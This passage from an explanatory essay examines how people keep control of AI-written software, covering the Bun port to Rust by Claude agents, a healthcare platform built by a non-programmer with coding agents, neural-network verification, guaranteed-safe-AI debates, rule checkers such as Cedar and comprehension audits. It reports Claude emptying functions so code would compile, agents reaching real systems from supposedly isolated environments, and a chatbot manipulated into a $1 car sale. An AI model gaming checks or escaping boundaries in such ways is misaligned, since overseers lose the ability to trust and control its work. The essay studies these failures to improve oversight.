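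In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Sumner describes porting all 535,496 lines of Bun to Rust in 11 days in May 2026, with up to 64 instances of Claude working at once. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. The change added just over a million lines, far more than one person could read in 11 days. Anthropic, which makes Claude, bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, so his account of the port's success is not independent.

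Sumner's main check was Bun's existing test suite, which makes more than a million comparisons between actual and expected results. Bun's developers had written the tests in TypeScript, so Claude did not have to translate them and could not carry its misunderstandings of the old program into them. He reports that nobody removed or skipped any tests and that he confirmed they were running. When every test passed on all six platforms, he knew the new program gave the expected results in the situations the tests covered.

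The old code served as a second check. Sumner asked for a close translation instead of elegant Rust, so that each new file resembled its original. At least two separate instances of Claude looked for mistakes in each piece of work. One reviewer noticed that the new code would have released the same memory twice. Sumner read much of the code beside the original and checked that the reviewers were catching real differences. Comparing the two versions can reveal mistakes in code that no test runs, but it cannot show that the old program was right, and at least one old error was carried over into the translation.

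Some translated lines looked right but behaved differently. Zig's `assert` always evaluates the expression it checks, but Rust leaves the similar-looking `debug_assert!` out of the version users receive. One of these checks contained a call that registered a file for automatic reloading, so reloading sometimes failed for users but worked in the developers' debug version. In another case, Claude left a temporary value in place, which cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded that limit.

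Sumner also had to correct the way the agents worked. When he asked for code that compiled, Claude replaced some troublesome functions with empty ones. He noticed this while reading the agents' output and told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. Emptying a function to make code compile is much like weakening a specification to make a proof succeed.

By 8 July, Sumner had fixed all 19 known regressions, which are faults that the old version did not have. The new version fixed 128 bugs in the last Zig release. Prisma, which runs customers' programs on Bun, reported that the memory leaks and connection fault it had with the old version were gone.

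The first general release in Rust, announced in *Bun 1.4* (2026), came out on 20 August, and more faults appeared afterwards. Two weeks later, the release notes in *Bun v1.4.1* (2026) listed 202 fixed issues, at least nine of them labelled as regressions in 1.4.0. For example, network requests with a time limit of four seconds or less could stop too early, and a command for deleting a directory and its contents failed. The notes do not separate mistakes in the port from faults in the many features that Bun added at the same time. Bun 1.4.2 fixed two more regressions, at least one of them introduced in 1.4.1. The earlier count of "19 known regressions" included only those found by July, though the later faults do not suggest that the port went badly wrong.

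The Rust compiler's protection is also incomplete. About 4% of the new code, or about 27,000 of 780,000 lines, is in blocks marked "unsafe", where programmers can bypass some of the compiler's memory checks. *Building Sound Evaluation Practices for Rust-Based Security Frameworks* (2026) cites two studies in which every memory-safety vulnerability involved unsafe code. Reviewers can at least use the markings to find this code. Bun also relies on large libraries written in C and C++, which Rust's compiler does not check.

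Sumner merged the port in May but kept it out of general releases for three months. Volunteers tried it during that time and the old version remained available, so he could still change his mind. Anthropic put the port into Claude Code sooner, on 17 June. Willison (2026) confirmed this from outside the company by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in the Claude Code program.

Few people could have supervised this port as well as Sumner, who had written the first version of Bun himself and knew where its memory faults came from. He argues that anyone who understood the Zig code will understand the Rust code, so the team's knowledge should still apply. The case shows what an expert could do with a familiar program, a very large test suite and an old version for comparison, but most new software has no old version.

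### A healthcare platform whose operator could not read the code

The woman who ran the platform that Ferris and Bonilla studied had no formal training in software and could not have built it without coding agents. The platform handled scheduling, payroll and note-taking support at a healthcare practice, along with background tasks such as access control and backups. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her in June and August 2026 and, where possible, compared her account with six months of project records, including decision logs and incident reports.

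She developed her way of working by trial and error. At the start of each session, the main coding agent read a rulebook, the current list of tasks and instructions from earlier sessions. She described the feature she wanted and approved or revised the agent's plan. After the agent wrote the code, the project's tests ran, and a second agent that had not seen the first one's conversation reviewed the change. The new version then went to a staging system, a private copy of the platform where she could try it. Nothing reached the live platform until she approved it.

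The operator used file permissions and the structure of the system to block the coding agents from live data. This is safer than telling them to stay away from it, since AI agents elsewhere have reached real systems they were not supposed to touch. Agents could propose lessons for the rulebook, but only she could accept them. Otherwise, an agent could have gradually rewritten the rules for its own work.

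For difficult decisions, she put the same question to models from several companies without showing any model the others' answers. She also had new agents carry out wider audits. However, the coding, reviewing and auditing agents all used Claude models, so they may have shared blind spots.

Ferris and Bonilla conclude that she kept control at the points where an agent's work would become permanent or affect the live platform. She needed to know what each reviewer had examined, what conclusions its result could support and what that result would trigger, but she did not need to follow every decision in the code. Adding another reviewing agent gave her more evidence, but she also had to judge that evidence.

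She was good at questioning tests. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told the researchers. To check a test, she had the fault it was meant to catch recreated and confirmed that the test failed. This requires much less programming knowledge than reading the code, and it gives evidence that the test can detect the fault, which a passing result alone does not.

Ferris and Bonilla also compared her checks with four outside lists that nobody had consulted when creating the checks. Three were well-known lists of common security weaknesses, and the fourth was the security rule of the US health-privacy law. The existing checks covered 69 of the 84 items, or 82%. That is impressive for someone without security training, though the lists are public and the AI models had probably been trained on them. Because the figure only counts items that had a check, it does not establish that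 the checks worked or that the platform was secure.

Several checks did not work. Some backup monitors confirmed that intermediate steps had happened, but not that a usable backup existed. For example, a backup job can finish on time but leave a file that nobody can open, and the practice would discover this only when it needed the file. A better check would restore the backup to a spare machine and look for a record that should be there.

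An audit also stopped running without reporting a failure. An operator who is used to hearing only about problems will take the lack of reports as good news. In another report, the pass rate left out any check that produced no result. If 45 of 50 checks pass, the pass rate is 90%. If the five failing checks then stop running, the pass rate rises to 100%, because the report counts only the 45 checks that still produce results.

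The most serious failure came from a monitor that could act on its own results. It misclassified long-running work as failed and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the platform. The operator had carefully restricted what the coding agents could change, but the monitor could do harm without her approval.

From these incidents, Ferris and Bonilla draw four concerns that apply to any check:

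- Does it observe the outcome people want, or something easier to measure?
- Is there evidence that it ran?
- Do missing or empty results stay visible?
- Is its power limited, so that a wrong result cannot immediately cause harm?

The worst failures were in things the operator could not see. She could open a page in staging and notice that an appointment was on the wrong day, but she had to rely on software for information about backups and audits.

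The operator had helped create the arrangements she described, so she may have judged them too kindly, although the records and her own list of failures reduce that risk. Without a comparison project, nobody can tell whether her methods led to fewer faults. Ferris and Bonilla do not claim that the platform was secure or complied with the law.

### What the cases have in common

| Case | What the checks observed | What the people responsible knew | Could they stop or change it in time? |
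|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 501 | The units under harsh conditions, but not on the new trajectory | Some conversions had no protection | No, the rocket broke up within seconds |
| CrowdStrike | Whether the update matched a faulty definition | The validator and earlier updates had succeeded | They stopped it after 78 minutes, too late for 8.5 million devices |
| xz | The public source, but not all of the released package | A trusted colleague had prepared the release | Yes, mostly by luck |
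| Bun | Results in tested situations and similarity to the old code | How the old program worked | Yes, before general release |
| Healthcare platform | Visible behaviour well, backups and audits poorly | What each feature should do, but not how the code worked | Yes for new code, but not for the automated repair |

In the first three cases, a true result reassured people about something it did not cover. Ariane's software had worked on Ariane 4, and CrowdStrike's update did match its definition, but the people responsible drew a broader conclusion than the check supported. Ferris and Bonilla's first question, about what a check observes, would have been the most useful to ask in both cases.

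In both the Ariane and healthcare platform failures, software responded to an error immediately, and the response did more harm than the error would have. On Ariane, the faulty calculation served no purpose and could have been ignored, but the inertial reference units shut down because of it, which destroyed the rocket. At CrowdStrike, the validator's approval had too much effect, because it helped send an update to millions of machines without a smaller trial first.

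People can manage without understanding most of the code if someone understands the assumptions behind the checks and knows how the system is likely to fail. The healthcare operator kept much of her control even though she could not read her platform's code, but someone who knew more about backups might have asked her agents for a test restoration on the first day. Ariane's engineers lost the rocket even though they understood the conversion well enough to list it as a risk. Freund needed considerable expertise to trace a slow login to a backdoor, and Sumner needed it to recognise bad workarounds.

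In the two projects where people mostly kept control, they could also try a change before it affected everyone. Sumner had three months to do this, and the healthcare operator had her staging system. CrowdStrike did this for its program but not for the update that failed. When software acts within seconds, as on Ariane, people have to do all of this testing before it runs.

These cases don't show how often people lose control. Investigators write long reports about disasters, but few people write them about ordinary releases that work. The Ariane board noted that the same review process had successfully handled thousands of problems, but most readers know only about the one it missed. The record can also look too good because some failures go unreported. An engineer whose port failed after 11 days might never have published an account, and a backdoor that nobody has noticed cannot appear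 in a case report.

The two projects with AI agents turned out fairly well, but they do not show that AI-written software is safer than the older software that failed. Researchers would have to choose projects before knowing how they ended to estimate how often AI-written software goes wrong. They could, for example, follow every large port that a group of companies starts in a given year using coding agents, including any they later abandon.

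## Learned models and autonomous agents: what can be specified and proved

The agents that ported Bun and built the healthcare platform produced ordinary code, which people could in principle read, test or prove correct. An AI model is harder to examine. Its source code is a fairly short program that multiplies and adds numbers, and almost everything interesting about its behaviour depends on those numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters slightly, over and over, until the model's outputs fit the examples. Nobody writes them as instructions, so a reviewer who wants to know why the model made a mistake has no line of code to look at.

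Program analysis still works on the surrounding program and can show, for example, that the multiplication never reads past the end of a list. But the maker of a self-driving car wants to know whether the network recognises pedestrians. To prove that it does, someone would have to state which combinations of pixel values show a pedestrian. Nobody can do this, which is why engineers train networks for the task.

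Researchers therefore prove narrower properties. The most common is local robustness, which means that no small change to a particular input alters the network's answer. They also prove limits on what a small, fixed network can output when it controls a machine.

### A proof about two neurons

A neuron in such a network typically adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a parameter, and replaces a negative result with 0. Suppose a tiny network controls a boiler. The network's input x is how many degrees the room is below the target temperature. Two neurons calculate h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, x − 2), and the network sets the boiler's power, in kilowatts, to y = 3h₁ − 3h₂. The owner wants to be sure that the power never exceeds 7 kW when the room is between 1 and 3 degrees below the target.

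A verifier starts with the input range, [1, 3] for x, then calculates a range for each neuron's output. The first gives h₁ in [1, 3]. For the second, x − 2 lies in [−1, 1], and replacing negative values with 0 gives h₂ in [0, 1]. The network's output is therefore at most 3 × 3 − 3 × 0 = 9 and at least 3 × 1 − 3 × 1 = 0. Since 9 is above the limit of 7, the verifier has not proved the property.

This is a false alarm of the same kind as the one about x − x. The calculation combined the highest value of h₁, which needs x to be 3, with the lowest value of h₂, which needs x to be 2 or less. The verifier can avoid this by splitting the range at 2, where the second neuron switches on:

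| Range of x | h₁ | h₂ | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3, using ranges only | 1 to 3 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 9 |
| 1 to 2 | x | 0 | 3x, so 3 to 6 |
| 2 to 3 | x | x − 2 | 3x − 3(x − 2), so exactly 6 |

The last two rows cover every possible x, and the power never exceeds 6 kW in either, so the property holds. If the owner had asked for a limit of 5 kW, the verifier could have returned a counterexample, x = 2, which she could check by running the network.

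Splitting takes much more computation in larger networks. Each neuron that might be on or off can double the number of cases, so 300 such neurons could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Practical verifiers calculate tighter bounds, which often settle a huge number of cases at once, and split only when necessary.

### What verifiers can prove about larger networks

An annual competition measures how far these methods reach. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, compare 13 tools on 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results varied greatly with the type of network:

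| Network | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to aircraft on avoiding collisions | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Stability of a small drone's controller | 275 | 80 | 68 | 12 |
| Classifiers of sentences sent to chatbots | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 |
| A large image classifier from an older design | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |

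When researchers first posed the collision-avoidance problems, some took days and others never finished, but three tools now solve all 186 within a time limit of about two minutes per problem. The rules apply to ranges of aircraft positions and speeds, which engineers can state precisely. When a network breaks a rule, a counterexample shows them where.

The transformers are more relevant to today's AI, because large language models use the same basic design with billions of parameters or more. The benchmark's designers deliberately made these two transformers shallow and narrow, and the models classify only about 60% of images correctly. The winning verifier still failed to settle 77 of the 200 problems, in which it had to determine whether changing each colour value by at most one step on a 255-step scale could change the classification. It did better on the network with 138 million parameters,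 partly because only a single pixel could change in some of those problems. The number of parameters alone is therefore a poor guide to what a verifier can handle.

A proof of robustness also does not show that the answer is right. The classifier that recognised wolves by the snow could be robust and still label a husky in snow a wolf. In the chatbot benchmark, researchers turned each sentence and its rewordings into lists of 30 numbers, then checked whether a small network gave the same answer everywhere in the smallest box containing those lists. Rewordings that the researchers did not generate may fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply. The proof also covers only the small network, which could screen messages for a chatbot, not the language model that writes the replies.

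The drone proof has a different gap. To make verification easier, the researchers replaced the equations of the drone's motion with a second small network trained to approximate them. The proof shows that the controller is stable for that approximation, but someone still has to check how closely the approximation matches the real drone.

People can train networks to be easier to verify, but this can reduce accuracy. One image classifier in the competition correctly classifies 84% of its test images, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66% stay correctly classified when colours change by up to two steps. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes four times as large, correctly classifies only 57% of the images.

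The verifier itself is part of the trusted base. A tool that reports a counterexample must supply it, so the organisers can check it by running the network, but a tool that reports a proof supplies nothing that a small proof checker could confirm. On the transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported that the property held in all 200 cases, although it came tenth overall and the winner reported this for only 123. ACT may have been right, but a program that always answered "proved" would probably also have scored full marks, because the benchmark's designers had removed most of the images with known counterexamples. They warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose faulty verifiers.

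The same question applies to the AI-written code of Vibecheck, the tool in second place. Two researchers built it in two months with Anthropic's agent Claude Code. The organisers recorded no wrong answers from it, but they could catch a false proof only if another tool found a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require proofs that others can check. Until then, an engineer who relies on such a tool has weaker evidence than one with a proof that Lean or Rocq has accepted.

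### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want guarantees about far more capable systems and their effects on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) defines a guaranteed safe system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier shows that the system meets the specification in the world model, either with a proof or with a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation.

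For an AI system that runs a boiler, the world model would describe the weather, the walls and the pipes. The specification might be that the pipes never freeze, and the verifier might show that the chance of a freeze is below one in a million each winter. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, the model need only cover the effects that matter to the specification, and where possible it should overestimate the danger, for example by assuming colder nights than anyone expects.

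The approach is attractive because a proof covers every situation the model includes, even those that testers missed and that an attacker or a capable AI system could search for. People would not have to understand the AI system or trust its motives, as long as they could check the proof and had good reason to believe the model is accurate.

That last condition limits how much anyone can rely on the number. Suppose the boiler model has a one in a hundred chance of omitting something important, such as a long power cut. The owner's real risk could then be slightly more than one in a hundred, even if the one-in-a-million calculation is correct. Several world models and cautious assumptions can make an omission less likely, but the verifier cannot calculate the chance that all the models omit the same thing.

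Another approach is to turn what a network has learned into ordinary code. In *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes an automated method that took a network trained to add numbers and produced a Python program that did the same. His group then translated the program into Dafny, a language for verified software, and proved that it added any numbers correctly, not only those in the training examples. This approach would solve much of the problem for tasks that have a short, exact algorithm. Tegmark calls it a toy example, and it gives little reason to expect that a short program could recognise pedestrians.

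### Dickson's objections and Omohundro's replies

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* sets out the most detailed practical case against these plans. Dickson begins with Fetzer's point about ordinary programs, that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the world. His example is the Perseverance lander. Its engineers used a verification tool to show that faults in its code would not make its software fail, but this did not establish whether the spacecraft would land. Dickson cites figures suggesting that about half of all Mars missions have failed, with software accounting for roughly 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would have saved about ten missions in a hundred, and forty would still have failed.

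His next two objections are about building the world model. He argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one unusually simple cell's life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect simulator would need accurate starting data, and Google researchers produced 1.4 petabytes of data by mapping about a millionth of a human brain.

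Dickson also doubts that AI will solve these modelling problems before dangerous systems exist. Finally, he objects that a proof about a physical machine is hard for anyone else to use. A buyer could check every step of a proof about a DNA synthesiser and still not know whether the machine on her bench matches the one in the proof. A customer who uses a chatbot over the internet is even less able to find out.

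Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote with Tegmark one of the papers that Dickson criticised, agreed with many of Dickson's specific points but drew different conclusions. He argued that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems because they can design new ones whose safety is provable. This is a good answer to the objection from Rice's theorem. It works for a new lock or payment system, but nobody can redesign the human immune system to make it easier to model.

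He added that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday events, and that engineers have precise models of fluids, materials and circuits. But knowing the laws does not always let engineers calculate what follows from them. They choose different approximations for different problems and correct them with measurements, which is why they still test aircraft whose physics they understand well.

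Omohundro's bridge example is stronger. An AI system could supply a design with a proof that it meets the engineering rules, and anyone could check the proof without trusting the designer. This would remove a source of error and corruption. But people wrote those rules for engineers who want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to fall could look for a weakness the rules do not cover, and the proof would still be valid.

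Omohundro was largely right about AI's ability to write proofs. He cited experts who expected AI systems to match people with PhDs at proving theorems by 2026, and Claude's proofs that real software libraries do not crash give that forecast some support. But Dickson had accepted that AI would probably help with proofs. His doubts were about models and specifications, where the evidence is much weaker.

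Dickson and Omohundro also had different targets in mind. Dickson considered whether anyone could prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, but a reader pointed out in a comment on his post that the proposals included narrower goals, such as synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Engineers can prove that a machine always checks orders against a list of forbidden sequences, but the proof would not cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list. Another reader asked Omohundro whether he hoped to prove that a brain-like AI system would always act safely. He said he was focused on protecting infrastructure, including software, cryptography and the hardware on which AI runs, from AI attacks.

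Dickson's argument against guarantees about harm in general is convincing, but it does not apply to this narrower programme. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* takes a similar position. It favours AI-built verified software but denies that this can replace work on AI safety. Verified software might stop an AI system from breaking into a power station, but the system might still persuade an employee to let it in.

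Young makes a more theoretical objection in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, arguing that specifying correct behaviour faces fundamental limits. One result is that even simplified forms of a system checking its own meaning are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. This may matter less in practice, since the verification competition included 100 networks that encoded logic puzzles from an NP-complete family, with up to 100 variables each, and four tools solved them all. A faster solver would still not help someone who cannot define "harmful", because it needs a specification to check.

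### How ARIA restated its aim

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded the largest test of these ideas described here, the Safeguarded AI programme. It began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, first author on the guaranteed safe AI paper. ARIA described the original goal as a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use scientific world models and proofs to understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. ARIA wanted guarantees like those people expect for nuclear power and passenger aviation.

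Ammann (2026), who had succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, published a new version of the thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in May. In the first version, the programme aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through verifiable gatekeepers. Ammann now considers timely international agreement less likely, and the programme aims instead to make society more resilient by helping people build secure software, hardware and infrastructure. AI had also advanced faster than expected, so ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained its own models and moved the £18 million set aside for it to tools that help AI agents write models, specifications and proofs.

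The first applications are in cybersecurity, where Dickson's objections are weakest and Ammann has better evidence that the approach works. In an earlier American programme, verified components such as the seL4 kernel withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter that carries people. ARIA changed course because of the pace of AI and the lack of international agreement. It still hopes to extend the methods to power grids, medical devices and scientific models before the programme ends in late 2027, so it has not accepted Dickson's view that such modelling is out of reach.

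The new thesis also acknowledges two of his concerns. It treats as an open problem how an outsider can know that a proof applies to the system in front of her. It also warns that as AI writes more of the proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people must therefore audit carefully. ARIA is funding tools that would show people edge cases and hidden assumptions. In experiments by Siu and colleagues, most people could not spot an unsafe specification, which suggests that these tools will be essential.

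### Verifying the software around the model

Engineers can often avoid proving anything about the model. In the boiler example, they could add a line of ordinary code that replaces any power setting above 7 kW with 7 kW. The limit would then hold for a network of any size, and the proof would take one line. ARIA's thesis describes a more elaborate version for industrial systems, in which a monitor watches the main controller, a backup can take over, and engineers verify the behaviour of the whole arrangement.

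This works because the code can read and change the relevant number. No such line of code can guarantee that the pipes never freeze, since that also depends on the weather and the boiler. Similarly, ordinary software can stop an AI agent from calling a payment service, but it cannot easily check whether a payment is wise.

In *Return of the Theorem*, the programming-language designer Erik Meijer (2026) proposes that an agent should never act directly. It should write its plan as a program in a simple logical language, and a separate checker should compare the plan with the organisation's formal rules before anything runs. If the checker cannot prove that the plan is safe, the agent has to write another. Courts presume innocence because convicting an innocent person is worse than freeing a guilty one. Meijer thinks agents call for the opposite presumption, because rejecting a safe plan does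 almost no harm. That is usually true, but refusing a safe request to turn on the heating could be dangerous on a freezing night.

One of his examples is a car dealer's chatbot that a customer persuaded to agree to sell a car for $1. Suppose the dealer's rule is that nobody may sell this model for less than $20,000. The checker looks for a price that the plan allows and the rule forbids. If the plan is to sell at $1, the checker finds that price and rejects the plan. If the plan is to accept any offer of at least $19,000, the checker might find $19,500 and reject the plan, even if no customer has offered that amount. If the plan is to sell at $21,000, no such price exists, so the sale can go ahead.

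Engineers can already write rules like this in Cedar, an open-source language that Amazon developed for permissions:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"sales",
  action == Action::"sell",
  resource
) when { context.price >= resource.floorPrice };
```

This allows the sales agent to sell a car if the price is at least that car's minimum. Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a request overrides any that permit it. Its developers proved both properties in Lean for a model of the program that applies the rules. Customers use a separate Rust version, which the developers compare with the model on large numbers of generated requests. The proof therefore covers only the model, and the evidence that the Rust version matches it comes from testing. But people can at least read the rules, which are much shorter than the agent's parameters.

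### An allowed way to sell a car for $1

Now suppose the dealer also lets the agent give refunds to unhappy customers, as long as no refund exceeds what the customer has paid. A persuasive customer, or a badly chosen sales target, could lead the agent to do this:

| Action | Rule | Result | Customer has paid in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell the car for $20,000 | The price is at least $20,000 | Allowed | $20,000 |
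| Refund $19,999 as a goodwill gesture | The refund is no more than the customer paid | Allowed | $1 |

Both actions obey the rules, and the customer has bought the car for $1. Checking the whole plan at once would not help, because no rule covers the total. The dealer needs a rule that the price minus all refunds must be at least $20,000. Cedar evaluates one request at a time, so the dealer's software would also have to record earlier refunds and supply that record with each new request.

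Even the better rule would allow the agent to include $19,999 worth of free accessories. The dealer could forbid that too, but only if he thinks of it. He might do better to limit what the agent can do, letting it sell cars but leaving refunds and gifts to a person. That makes the agent less useful, but gives the dealer far fewer combinations to consider.

Meijer calls his scheme "watertight" because an independent checker rejects any false proof. Barring bugs in the checker, that is true of the proof check, but not of the formal specification, which software translates from the user's request. If the translation is wrong, the agent can satisfy the specification without doing what the user asked. The errors that experts made in CLEVER's short specifications suggest that this will happen often enough to matter.

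The method also requires the agent to describe its actions before taking any of them. This works for a sale, but an agent looking for a fault in a program must see the result of one test before it can choose the next. Engineers could check each step separately, but they would miss harm that arises only from the steps in combination. They could also let the agent work freely in an isolated copy of the system and check only what leaves it, much as the healthcare operator did with her staging system.

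### Boundaries that nobody has tested

Rules and isolation protect people only if the agent has no way around them. A permission checker cannot block a payment that never passes through it, and an agent with a stolen password may be able to contact the bank directly. In 2026, AI agents under test reached real organisations' systems from environments their developers believed were isolated. These incidents imply that people should treat a boundary as an assumption until they have tried to break it, even when they have proved every rule inside it.

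Part of this work suits formal verification. Engineers can prove that a kernel such as seL4 keeps programs apart, or that every route from an agent to the payment service passes through the checker. They also have to confirm that the running system has the settings the proof assumes, and that nobody has since added another connection. A skilled attacker should then try to get out, because whoever listed the routes may have missed one.

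When the boundary holds, the checker can block an action before it happens, which a proof about the model's parameters would not do. Nobody has to notice the danger and intervene while the agent is working. For an agent that can make hundreds of payments in a minute, such a check may be the only way to stop it in time.

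## Rules and audits that demand human understanding

A permission checker can block an agent's payment without anyone watching, but somebody has to write its rules and notice when they are wrong. An institution could require the people responsible for a piece of work to show that they understand it before it goes ahead. Nuclear regulators require this of reactor operators, but aviation regulators do not require it of the engineers who write flight software. The European Union will soon impose a weaker requirement on people who oversee certain AI systems.

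### Flight software and reactor operators

A company that wants approval for aircraft software normally follows DO-178C, a 2011 industry standard that the US Federal Aviation Administration recognises in *AC 20-115D* (2017). The company supplies evidence about the software and its development, such as requirements, reviews and test results. The standard does not require engineers to explain the code to an examiner.

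RTCA's *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (DO-333, 2011) allows formal proofs to serve as part of the evidence. It adds to, modifies and replaces some of the standard's objectives for companies that use formal methods. Joyce's *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011), written when the supplement was still a draft, explained that a proof would have to be "at least as good as" the conventional approach. NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies* said the supplement greatly improved the prospects for using proofs in certification, but expected companies to need more guidance. In 2012 NASA commissioned a study from Boeing and Rockwell Collins to provide some.

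Tests and proofs are equally good evidence whether a person or an AI agent wrote the code. But a company could in principle have agents assemble most of the evidence for an audit, and then find that nobody on its staff can explain the software when it fails in use.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Part 55—Operators' Licenses* requires anyone who wants to operate a reactor's controls to pass a written examination and an operating test. The written questions sample up to 14 subjects, including reactor theory, emergency procedures and how safety systems fail. In the operating test, the applicant walks through the plant with an examiner and responds to alarms and emergencies, usually on a simulator. Applicants can reapply two months after a first failure, six months after a second and two years after any further failure.

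A licence covers one plant, and operators must requalify regularly to keep it. They take an operating test every year and a written examination in each training cycle of at most two years. They must also work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts per quarter. An operator who works fewer shifts must complete 40 hours under supervision, including a full tour of the plant, before returning to duty. These rules directly address Bainbridge's concern that people who only monitor a process lose the skill to take it over.

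Plant owners may write the tests themselves, but the NRC must approve them. NRC staff also refuse to let a plant use the same test material on two successive days, even if the first day's applicants sign a confidentiality agreement.

The nuclear rules are a working precedent for requiring understanding as a condition of a job. But they suit a plant that changes slowly. An examiner could not write a new test for each of the thousands of changes a large software company merges in a month. The rules also require exams for the people who run the reactor, not its designers.

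### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to AI systems classed as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification* (2024) quotes its requirement that developers design these systems so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use. Overseers should be able to understand what the systems can and cannot do, and to interpret their outputs correctly.

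The EU postponed these duties in July 2026. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 (law firm Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026) to 2 December 2027 (Slovenian regulator AKOS, *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*). For products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices, the rules start to apply in August 2028 (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*).

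Article 14's effect will depend on how regulators test compliance. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts two approaches. In the first, an inspector would use a checklist to confirm that the overseer has had training, knows that people tend to trust AI too much, and has a stop button. The second would test the oversight itself, with an inspector watching people monitor the system for a set time and recording whether they noticed bad outputs and overrode them correctly.

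The second approach takes far more work, but someone with no real control could easily pass a checklist. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), an overseer must have the right information available, notice it, and interpret it correctly. Training certificates and stop buttons establish none of these. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), add that a person who approves an agent's work has to follow its plan, current state and earlier actions at the same time, and that today's interfaces do not support this.

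Article 14 also concerns oversight of systems in use. A company could comply with it even if none of its developers understood the code that a coding agent wrote for the system.

### The Cognitive Integrity Threshold

Any rule that demands understanding must specify how much is enough. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) argues that this depends on who needs to understand what, and for what purpose. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a minimum for each role, which they call the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. Someone below it can still approve an AI system's output, but the approval is meaningless because they could not tell when to withhold it.

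The threshold has three parts, and strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. The person must be able to find faults in a plausible answer, rebuild the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and recognise when to stop and call for help. Software developers need to know the program's assumptions and invariants, how it can fail, and why it is structured as it is, but they do not have to remember syntax.

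For the bank transfer, the engineer responsible would have to know that the total must never change, that the routine assumes two different accounts and one transfer at a time, and that a changed total is a reason to halt transfers immediately. She could know all this without being able to recite any of the code.

Lin and colleagues want organisations to test periodically whether developers have these abilities without AI help, for example by inserting a bug and asking the developer to diagnose it. A developer who can debug only by handing the problem back to the AI system has fallen below the threshold. The organisation should then redesign the work, narrow the person's role, or give the responsibility to someone who can exercise it, because otherwise the developer is there only to take the blame.

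They also claim that oversight tends to collapse suddenly at the threshold, because AI assistance hides the loss of understanding until something unusual happens. This is plausible, but the paper presents no new data, and nobody has measured where the threshold lies for any job. A gradual decline could look just as sudden if serious faults are rare. The three parts are more useful as a guide to what to test than as evidence that a sharp limit exists.

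### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues also propose a test of understanding with consequences in their October 2026 paper, which found fewer review comments per line on GitHub. They know of no published scheme that makes demonstrated understanding a condition for a leading AI developer to continue its work. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, but auditors for that standard check whether management processes exist. In September both companies promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, but neither promised to let them test what staff understand.

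In a comprehension audit, independent experts choose a "contribution", a piece of research or development with one purpose, such as a completed experiment or a change to how the company trains a model. It may include hundreds of code changes. Auditors can choose it at random, or because it is important, is new or seems to have had little human review. They study the code, results and records before telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice.

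The people who directed the work and accepted its results must answer questions about it, however much of it AI did. For each important aspect, at least one of them must be able to give an adequate answer, so no single person has to know everything. They may use AI tools during the meeting to find and display material, but not to analyse it or compose answers. They must also say if they learned something only after finishing the work.

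| Required understanding | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Deep | Design, how the code behaves, and how the team made its decisions |
| Familiarity | Main findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited | Why a trained model behaves as it does, which experts in general cannot yet explain |

The team passes, passes conditionally or fails. A conditional pass covers gaps in less critical parts, or knowledge lost when a colleague left, and sets a deadline for fixing them. The team fails if it has even one critical gap. It must then pause development of the contribution and any release that depends on it, including releases for internal use, until the auditors confirm that someone understands the contribution. After repeated failures, the whole unit loses permission to release anything and must withdraw affected versions.

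The paper gives a fictional example of what the auditors would look for. A team has built a program that trains many versions of a model, scores each one and automatically passes the best to other teams. The team leader explains the design well and says that the program excludes any training run that stops early. An auditor asks to see where the code does this. The code instead keeps such runs and fills in any missing scores with the median of the other runs' scores.

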